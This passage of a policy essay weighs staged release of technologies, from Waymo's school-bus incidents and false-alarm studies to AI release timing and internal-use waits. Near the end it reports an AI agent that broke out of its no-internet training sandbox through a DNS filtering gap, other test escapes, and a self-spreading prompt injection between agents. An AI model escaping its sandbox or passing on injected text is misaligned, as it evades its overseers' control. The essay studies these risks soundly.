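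Years of good results on city streets could not show that Waymo's cars would recognise a closed freeway lane. But because Waymo had added freeways as a separate step, California could stop the freeway service without ending the service in cities.

Waymo has had a longer-running problem with school buses. American drivers must stop when a bus is letting children on or off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car in Georgia failed to stop properly. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company updated its software but refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

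Waymo's robotaxis kept passing school buses after a software fix in 2025. According to the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, a car in Austin asked a remote worker in Michigan for help on 12 January 2026, received the wrong answer and drove on past the bus. Five human drivers also passed that bus. Chen (2026), in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, reports that the regulator has begun to question whether the fix worked. Most of the incidents it knows about happened after Waymo said the new software was in every car, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

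None of these incidents is known to have injured a child. In a separate case in January 2026, a Waymo car hit and slightly injured a child who ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica (Insurance Journal, *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School*, 2026). If Waymo's estimates are roughly right, its cars have avoided about 840 injury crashes, so halting the whole service over the school bus incidents would probably have caused more injuries than it prevented. Keeping the cars away from schools at the start and end of the day would have given up much less of that safety benefit.

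### The cases nobody records

Recombinant DNA and Waymo are fairly famous, but most examples of caution are not. A technology can turn out harmful or harmless, and people can restrict it early or release it freely, which gives four outcomes:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Restricted early** | prevented harm, which is hard to prove | false alarm |
| **Released freely** | disaster, which historians study | smooth launch, which few people study |

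According to the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, only five of the 34 case studies in the two *Late lessons* volumes describe precautionary action. These five include France's ban on the pesticide Gaucho in 1999 and the European ban on hormones in cattle feed. While preparing the first volume, the editors invited industry representatives to suggest cases of needless precaution, but received no suitable examples.

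### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

To find needless restrictions, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts, and compiled 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They accepted a case only if a government had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence had shown with "high confidence", meaning at least 67 per cent, that the risk did not exist.

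| Their verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| The jury is still out | 32 | mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Real risk | 28 | acid rain |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | the MMR vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | nuclear power |
| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | saccharin |

Nuclear power falls under "too narrow a definition" because its critics objected to its cost and waste as well as the risk of accidents, so showing that accidents are rare would not answer them. Nitrites count as a trade-off because they can form cancer-causing chemicals but also prevent botulism, a deadly form of food poisoning. American regulators lowered the permitted amount of nitrites instead of banning them.

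The definition excludes some serious mistakes. Fewer British parents vaccinated their children after claims that the MMR vaccine caused autism. Research has found no such link, but the case does not count because no government restricted the vaccine. A company that abandons a safe product for fear of lawsuits would not count either.

### The four accepted cases

In January 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, killing one. It resembled the virus that caused the 1918 pandemic, and President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when officials suspended the programme because of 107 reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. Six of the cases were fatal. The pandemic never came. Hansen and Tickner put direct spending at more than $100 million, and lawsuits probably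 cost about as much again.

Caution about the flu led the government to release a vaccine quickly. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but others feared that distribution would then take too long. The government could also have vaccinated a million people first. The syndrome affected between one in 100,000 and one in 200,000 of those vaccinated, so five to ten cases would have appeared where fewer than one was expected. That might have been enough to raise the alarm, but waiting for the cases would have taken weeks of the time left before the flu season.

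Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, carried an American cancer warning from 1977 because it caused bladder tumours in rats. Scientists later concluded that the mechanism behind the tumours does not apply to humans, and Congress removed the warning in 2000.

Food irradiation kills bacteria and insects with radiation. American regulators withdrew permission for irradiated canned bacon in 1968 after animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. A World Health Organization review found the technique safe for consumers in 1981, and the United States approved it for spices in 1983. One estimate put the benefits at 2.2 to 2.8 times the costs.

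In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected heavy losses from southern corn leaf blight. The disease returned but did much less damage than the year before, probably because of the weather.

Only saccharin and food irradiation involved restrictions on a product or technology, so the review offers just two clear examples of the mistake that opponents of staged release fear. Hansen and Tickner suggest that governments can correct such mistakes quickly. That was true of swine flu, but 15 years passed between the decision on irradiated bacon and the approval of irradiated spices, and the saccharin warning lasted 23 years. Hansen and Tickner also argue that false alarms can encourage innovation, since the doubts about saccharin created a market for other sweeteners. That benefit has to be weighed against the cost of developing substitutes for something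 that was already safe.

### Did the review count uncertain risks as real?

The review grew out of *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), which concluded that worries about false alarms were not a reasonable argument against precaution. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox replied the same year, welcoming the attempt to count false alarms but objecting to the method.

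Cox (2007) argued in *Regulatory False Positives* that the team classed highly uncertain risks as "real" even where nobody had demonstrated any harm. In some cases they treated a regulator's deliberately pessimistic assumption as the true value, and in others they took a statistical association as proof of cause. They accepted the fears about dioxin, an industrial pollutant, partly on the basis of an assumption about how much contaminated soil children would swallow. Cox argued that such criteria could let a nonexistent risk pass as real, which might be why the team found so few false alarms.

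The published list partly supports this objection. It classes the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk alongside damage to the ozone layer, although the evidence for the two is hardly comparable. But most of the "real" risks would probably pass a stricter test, since they also include global warming, second-hand smoke and asbestos in schools.

The 32 unresolved cases matter more, because if all of them proved harmless and a government had acted in each, false alarms would rise from four to 36, or 41 per cent of the list. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they published their categories so that others could repeat the exercise.

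The search also missed at least one strong candidate, the NIH's rules on recombinant DNA. Those rules were a government response to a suspected risk, and later evidence suggested that the risk was negligible for most experiments. The 88 cases do include genetically modified organisms, but they are classed as unresolved.

### A sample that starts at launch

Even if all 88 cases were classified perfectly, they could not be used to estimate how often governments raise false alarms, because a few writers, several of them critics of regulation, supplied most of the list. The figure of four in 88 mainly measures how often those writers were right to call an alarm false. If they had left out acid rain and global warming, the proportion of false alarms would have been higher without any change in how governments behave.

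The review is even less useful for estimating how often new technologies prove harmful, because its 88 cases exclude technologies that nobody worried about.

To estimate how often widely used technologies cause serious harm, researchers would have to choose technologies before knowing how they turned out. They could draw at random from old patent records, trade catalogues or exhibition lists until they had 200 that came into wide use. They would define serious harm in advance, follow each technology for perhaps 40 years, and record any early warnings and restrictions. If one in ten caused serious harm, they could estimate that share to within about four percentage points.

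Medicine already has something close to this. The study described earlier included all 222 novel drugs approved over ten years, whether or not they later caused trouble, and found that 32 per cent had a safety event. Those drugs had passed years of testing, so the figure cannot be applied to technologies that nobody had to test.

Early restrictions may still have prevented harm that would otherwise appear in the results, so the researchers would need to compare similar technologies that governments treated differently. The sample would also be much better for estimating how often harm occurs than how bad it gets. If one technology in a thousand causes a catastrophe, a random sample of 200 has about an 82 per cent chance of containing none, and a single catastrophe could outweigh all the other harm combined.

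## The arguments for and against staged release

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often new technologies cause serious harm, so a decision to stage a release has to rest partly on argument. Most of the arguments concern either the harm that waiting prevents or the benefits people go without in the meantime.

### A rule for waiting

Waiting pays when the expected harm it prevents exceeds the benefit it forgoes. Suppose a release has a probability *p* of causing a loss *L*, and a wait of *T* months would let people prevent a fraction *f* of that loss. If the public would have gained *b* a month from the technology, waiting pays when

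*f* × *p* × *L* > *b* × *T*

In an invented example, an AI model is good at breaking into computers, and releasing it now has a 20 per cent chance of setting off attacks that cost $1 billion. Waiting six months would let defenders prevent 60 per cent of the damage, but the public would lose $15 million of benefit for each month of delay. The wait would therefore prevent an expected $120 million of harm and forgo $90 million of benefit, a net gain of $30 million.

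Now suppose a rival publishes an equally capable model after three months. Attackers then have such a model whatever the first company does, so the company has no reason to keep waiting. By then it has forgone $45 million, and whether the wait was worthwhile depends on how much of the protection defenders had finished.

| Invented figures, $ million | Harm prevented | Benefit forgone | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
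| No rival, six-month wait | 120 | 90 | +30 |
| Rival at three months, half the protection finished | 60 | 45 | +15 |
| Rival at three months, a quarter finished | 30 | 45 | −15 |
| Rival at three months, half finished, company waits six months anyway | 60 | 90 | −30 |

The conclusion reverses if defenders have finished less than 37.5 per cent of the protection by the halfway point (45 ÷ 120). That could easily happen, given how slowly open-source projects fixed the flaws Anthropic reported to them in 2026.

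The last row assumes that the public gains nothing from the rival's model. If people can use that model instead, they lose little by waiting the extra three months, but the wait doesn't protect anyone either.

A company usually has to decide without knowing what its rivals will do. If defenders would be a quarter finished at three months, waiting is better on average as long as the chance of a rival's release at that point is below two-thirds. The result is also sensitive to *p*, the risk of a new kind of attack. With no rival, the six-month wait is better only if *p* is at least 15 per cent, and probably no one could tell a 14 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one.

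### Finding harm while few people are exposed

The simplest argument for staged release is that harm found early affects fewer people. Suppose a product injures one user in 1,000, and its maker notices the pattern after ten injuries. A first stage of 10,000 users would lead to about ten injuries, while a launch to a million people at once could lead to about 1,000. The argument assumes that the harm appears during the first stage, that someone is tracking injuries, and that the maker can halt the release. The first assumption failed for X-rays, which caused cancers that appeared far too late for a trial of any reasonable length to catch.

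Early stages are also poor at detecting deliberate misuse. Suppose one user in a million would use an AI model for a serious attack. A first stage of 10,000 users has a 1 per cent chance of including such a person, so it will almost certainly pass without an attack. A release to 100 million people would include about 100 of them. The small stage keeps the model away from nearly all these people while it lasts, but the absence of attacks during it is almost no evidence that the full release will be safe.

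The best reply is that a maker can hire people to behave like attackers instead of waiting for real ones, but this works only for attacks the testers think of. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the methods for anticipating misuse as immature, because what a model can do depends on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. It adds that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

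### Releases that cannot be undone

A maker who withholds a technology can still release it later, but some releases, such as publishing a model's weights, cannot be undone. Waiting before such a release is therefore valuable if the maker will learn something in the meantime.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that publishing a model would bring $80 million in benefits but has a 10 per cent chance of causing a $1,000 million loss. The expected value of publishing it now is −$20 million. If the company first runs a test that would catch half of all dangerous models, and publishes only if the model passes, the expected value rises to $26 million before subtracting the cost of the delay. If the test catches nothing, the value stays at −$20 million before that cost, however long the test takes.

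The main objection to staged release is that the necessary tests may never be developed. Zhang reports that in February 2026, after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. The company expected that ruling out the next level of danger might soon be difficult or impossible. The same month, David Krueger told Canadian MPs not to expect any amount of investment to solve the problem in the foreseeable future. If he is right, a rule that required proof of safety would postpone open release indefinitely.

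However, a test can be worth waiting for even if it does not prove safety. The test in the example misses half of all dangerous models and still turns a bad decision into a good one. Before delaying an irreversible release, a maker should ask whether it has a particular test or repair to carry out, and how long that will take.

### What people lose while they wait

Delaying a technology delays its benefits, and some people cannot wait for them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. He expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If that is even partly true, a delay of a few months across the whole field would lead to many preventable deaths. Amodei takes this harm seriously but still argues for slower progress in AI.

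One argument for staged release is that it can delay some uses more than others. A developer could give medical researchers early access to an AI model but withhold its ability to attack computers, which would lose little of the medical benefit. This is harder when the same skill has both helpful and harmful uses. A model that can analyze viruses well enough to design a vaccine may also help someone make a virus more dangerous.

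A careless release can also deprive people of a technology's benefits. After one badly handled crash, Cruise lost its permits in California and later its funding, and its passengers lost the service. A fair estimate of what people lose by waiting would subtract what they could lose if rushing led to a longer interruption.

### Flaws that appear only in wide use

Laboratory tests cannot reproduce what happens when millions of people use a product in ways its designers never considered. As the rule of three shows, even a large trial can miss a rare harm. Delaying release does not help find these harms if nobody is using the product in the meantime.

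Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool from the health software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis, so the tool was partly predicting cases that doctors already suspected.

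This is a good argument against long private testing, but a much weaker one against staged release. In a staged release, Epic's tool would have failed in the first few hospitals to use it, before hundreds of others relied on it. A staged release eventually reaches as many people as a sudden launch does, and the maker can correct the product along the way.

Developers can also simulate some effects of wide use. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI published research on a prompt injection that spreads like a worm. An AI agent that reads the hostile text copies it into its own output, where other agents read it and do the same. According to Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), OpenAI found this in simulated training and saw no real-world effects. If the problem had first appeared among a million connected agents, it would have been much harder to contain.

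### The Oracle's Gambit

The third argument for staging is that defenders need time, because they have more to do than attackers. An attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and publish it, then wait for users to install it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) turns this argument into a mathematical game and applies it to Mythos Preview.

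The players in the game are an AI laboratory, a defender and an attacker. The laboratory moves first. It can give a new model to everyone at once, give it to the defender alone for up to 48 weeks, or withhold it from both sides throughout the game. Anyone without the new model uses the previous one.

Each week, the defender and the attacker then each choose one step to attempt on one flaw, and their chance of success depends on which model they have. The attacker can also take a shortcut by studying a published patch to work out what it fixes. A working exploit can do damage every week, in proportion to the share of users who have not installed the patch. That share falls steadily and reaches zero about nine weeks after the patch comes out.

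| Estimated chance of success per weekly attempt | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---:|---:|
| Find a flaw | 22% | 31% |
| Write an exploit | 14% | 26% |
| Work back from a patch to an exploit | 17% | 29% |
| Write a patch | 24% | 31% |
| Test a patch | 29% | 37% |

A step with a 31 per cent chance of success takes 1 ÷ 0.31 weeks on average, or about 3.2. Adding up the steps for a single flaw, and ignoring the attacker's shortcut, shows why it matters who has the better model:

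- If both sides have Opus 4.6, the exploit is ready after 11.7 weeks and the patch after 13.2. The attacker is ahead by a week and a half.
- If both have Mythos, the exploit takes 7.1 weeks and the patch 10.2, so the attacker's lead doubles to about three weeks.
- If only the defender has Mythos, the patch still takes 10.2 weeks but the exploit takes 11.7. The defender is now ahead by a week and a half.

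Landolt and colleagues also found this in the full game. When they upgraded both sides from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to Mythos, attacks became more frequent and the defender was hardly better off.

In this form of the rule for waiting, the laboratory tries to maximise the defender's welfare minus a fixed penalty for every week it keeps the model from the attacker. For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos, with two flaws, the best choice was to give the defender a 24-week head start. Compared with releasing the model to everyone at once, this cut the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27, or by about a fifth. Withholding the model from both sides was worse because it gave the defender no advantage.

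The general result is more believable than the figure of 168 days. Landolt and colleagues had no data on what delay costs a laboratory, so they tried a range of values and picked one for which a limited wait is best. A high enough cost would have favoured immediate release. With one flaw instead of two, the best head start falls from 168 days to 84.

The chances of success are also estimates. Five copies of GPT-5.1, each playing a different kind of security expert, made them after reading published test results. When Landolt and colleagues varied these estimates at random, a head start remained the best choice in 80 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the pair of models compared.

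Some of the other assumptions help the defender. The defender can always see how far the attacker has got, which no real company can do. A single defender also represents everyone with software to protect, whereas Glasswing began with about 50 organisations. But the attacker cares only about doing damage, not about expense or arrest, which probably makes the game more dangerous than reality.

The game leaves out leaks, rival laboratories and safeguards on the public version. Anthropic relied on such safeguards when it released Fable 5, 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview. The game also includes at most three flaws, while Anthropic's models reported tens of thousands. With so many, the limit may be how fast people can check and repair them, and a longer head start would help only if those people could keep up. The game's results do support funding them, because testing patches and writing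 them had the most influence of the five skills on how often attacks succeeded.

### If rivals will not wait

A head start ends early if an attacker gets a comparable model from somebody else. Zhang cites an Epoch AI estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year, and AISI found a shorter gap on hacking tasks, so a comparable open model might appear before a 168-day head start is over. If a rival's release is certain and close, a company that waits loses customers and protects almost nobody.

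One reply is that rivals' behavior can change. Several developers held back their own models in 2019 after OpenAI withheld GPT-2. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) claims that good practices spread through competition for staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. This is his own account of his company's influence, and outsiders would find it hard to check.

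A law can remove the advantage of going first at home by making every company in the country wait, but it cannot bind companies abroad. Amodei opposes stopping AI development partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, draws the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry. He thinks that making very advanced AI safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, so he wants the United States to pause research as soon as possible and negotiate a slowdown with China.

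Much of the disagreement over staged release is about how long the safety work will take. If it takes a year, a country with a one-year lead can do it alone without falling behind. No lead is long enough for ten years of work, so the only choices then would be to agree with other countries to wait or to risk going ahead before the work is done.

### Who gets access

Restricted access gives power to the people who receive it and to whoever chooses them. Approved companies get a tool that their competitors lack. Independent researchers may not be able to test the maker's claims. *Model access for third parties* expects public models to trail the best internal ones by three to six months, and warns that outsiders' disadvantage will grow as AI speeds up research.

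Published rules for admission, a fixed end date, and a neutral body to make the decisions would reduce the unfairness without giving criminals the model. But each additional person with access makes a leak more likely, so a maker cannot make the access list both very fair and very safe.

Narayanan and Kapoor raise a deeper objection, that policy should aim at resilience, making society better able to withstand and recover from harm, instead of trying to limit who has powerful AI. They expect most of the risk to come from how people use AI rather than from its development. They also expect its use in hospitals, courts and other high-stakes settings to spread over decades, which would leave time to adapt. Regulators aimed at resilience after the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading helped cause a brief collapse in share prices. They introduced new curbs that halt trading in an emergency,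 and did not try to decide who could own a trading program.

They also doubt that restrictions would last, because the cost of building an equally capable model keeps falling. In the meantime, restrictions would leave many products relying on a few companies' models, so one weakness could affect them all, much as worms spread widely when most computers ran Windows. Harmful requests to a model also often look the same as harmless ones. Someone who asks for a persuasive email may be selling shoes or trying to steal passwords, but an email filter can catch the fraud whether a person or a model wrote it.

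Their case is persuasive for harms that people can detect and repair, such as fraud, but weaker for a harm that is very large the first time it happens. It also depends on slow adoption, and hospital rules that slow adoption by doctors don't apply to criminals. OpenClaw reached hundreds of thousands of enthusiasts within weeks because they didn't need any institution's approval to use it.

Staged release can also support resilience, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's aim. Patching a country's computers makes the country more resilient, but it takes time. A short head start for defenders can therefore help, as long as they use it to make repairs and it then ends. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a temporary restriction could become permanent, and that the repairs might never happen because everyone is relying on the restriction.

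### OpenAI's pause of September 2026

A company runs a model long before the public can use it, and an incident at OpenAI showed that an unreleased model can also cause problems. All the arguments so far leave out this risk because they are based on the assumption that danger begins at release.

On 20 September 2026, an AI agent in a training run was working on a task that involved searching for information, but it was supposed to be cut off from the internet. After failing to reach a search engine directly, it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system computers use to look up internet addresses, and used it to contact a public chatbot outside the company.

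OpenAI responded by pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI later wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that the pause lasted until 1 October. ChatGPT and the public API kept running during those eleven days. The public had never had access to the models that OpenAI considered too risky to run.

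*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. It was the second such pause in about a month.

Beijing Business Today reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes in the September incident, and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI rated the incident as less serious than earlier ones, and no harm from it is known. Still, 18 minutes is a long time for software, and the Slammer worm spread across the internet in less time. The agent had also broken out even though its training penalised such behaviour. OpenAI said it would not restart the affected run and would begin a new one with more measures to keep the model to its task.

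On 18 November OpenAI published safety measures for three stages: research, use by staff and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training now takes place without an internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the work stops automatically, and a separate system can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. These measures extend staged release to work inside the company, where giving a model more freedom now also has to be justified.

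Testing can also affect outsiders. Beijing Business Today reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and disclosed three escapes. A partner had isolated the test environment incorrectly, and Claude models reached real servers on the internet. Two of the affected companies had not noticed until Anthropic told them. The escape rate is very low, but developers run such tests constantly, and a million runs at that rate would produce about 21 escapes.

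A company that withholds a model from the public for months keeps it from criminals, but may be using it intensively itself all that time.

### When should the clock start?

The most valuable internal use of an advanced model is to help build the next one. If each model speeds up work on its successor, progress could become very fast. This process is called recursive self-improvement. In November 2026 Amodei proposed a law against the extreme version, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. A company that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve future models. Lifland quotes the proposed wait as "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", which a government agency could extend substantially.

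Anthropic also promised to try a voluntary wait of 14 days. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström considers this absurdly short in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes that six more generations of Claude might follow once self-improvement takes off, and six such waits would total 84 days.

Lifland has estimated what the waits would achieve, assuming that a law took effect in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model:

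| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---:|---:|
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

These figures are the middle values of very wide ranges, and they come from a model of events that nobody has observed. The comparison between policies is probably more reliable than the dates. Lifland estimates that postponing the main training of one model by six weeks, while research continued, would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days. He estimates that a company would slow down much more by not using its best model for research than by postponing a training run.

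Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, accepts the waiting period but wants it to start later. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), he proposes that no model should help build its successor until the public has been able to use it for at least 90 days. He argues mainly that building a successor is the most dangerous use of a model, so a company that does not trust its model with the public should trust it even less to build the next one. He would let companies take time to add safeguards before release and let the public version refuse to help with advanced AI research.

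Patel also fears that companies will stop releasing their best models. Willison quotes Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, as saying in 2024 that the models in its laboratories were "not that far ahead" of what the public could use for free. Patel expects the gap to grow, because releasing a model takes work that slows down research and may provoke a public reaction. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes his evidence from a leaked investor letter, which estimated that Anthropic itself accounted for about a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10 per cent in the first half of the year.

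*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from the summer of 2026, had already made a similar case. It points out that Anthropic's staff began using Mythos on 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it. If only a company and a few officials know what its best model can do, the rest of society cannot prepare, and whoever controls the model may gain enormous power. The essay recommends delaying public release only if the company also slows development and internal use. It concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, and that public release may help rivals' AI research.

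Patel's premise is partly right, because a monitoring system that cannot catch a customer planning an attack is unlikely to catch a model secretly sabotaging its successor. But a model could be unsafe to sell because terrorists would buy it, yet reasonably safe for a small team of vetted researchers to use under close supervision. Patel's rule would forbid internal research on such a model because of a danger that arises mainly outside the company.

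AdamYedidia, who is otherwise largely persuaded, doubts that 90 trouble-free days would be strong evidence that a model can safely build its successor. Patel's concession makes the problem worse, because if the public version refuses to do advanced AI research, public use won't reveal how the model behaves when it does such research. It might still reveal general faults, such as a habit of lying about finished work.

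Patel's rule, which starts the clock at release, would also give companies a stronger reason to release before their safeguards are ready. Under both Amodei's rule and Patel's, a company that spends an extra month on safeguards before launch loses a month of sales. Under Patel's, it also falls a month behind on its next model. Patel's rule would need a minimum standard for safeguards, and someone outside the company to judge whether the company had met it.

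Both rules would be hard to enforce. Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but not when it finished training one or which model its researchers are using today. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race*, which discusses a related plan to open internal models to outsiders, warns that a company might offer a weakened version or charge so much that hardly anyone could use it. Amodei proposes checking compliance by placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, with roughly the access employees have. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and he wants the law to require every leading developer to do the same.
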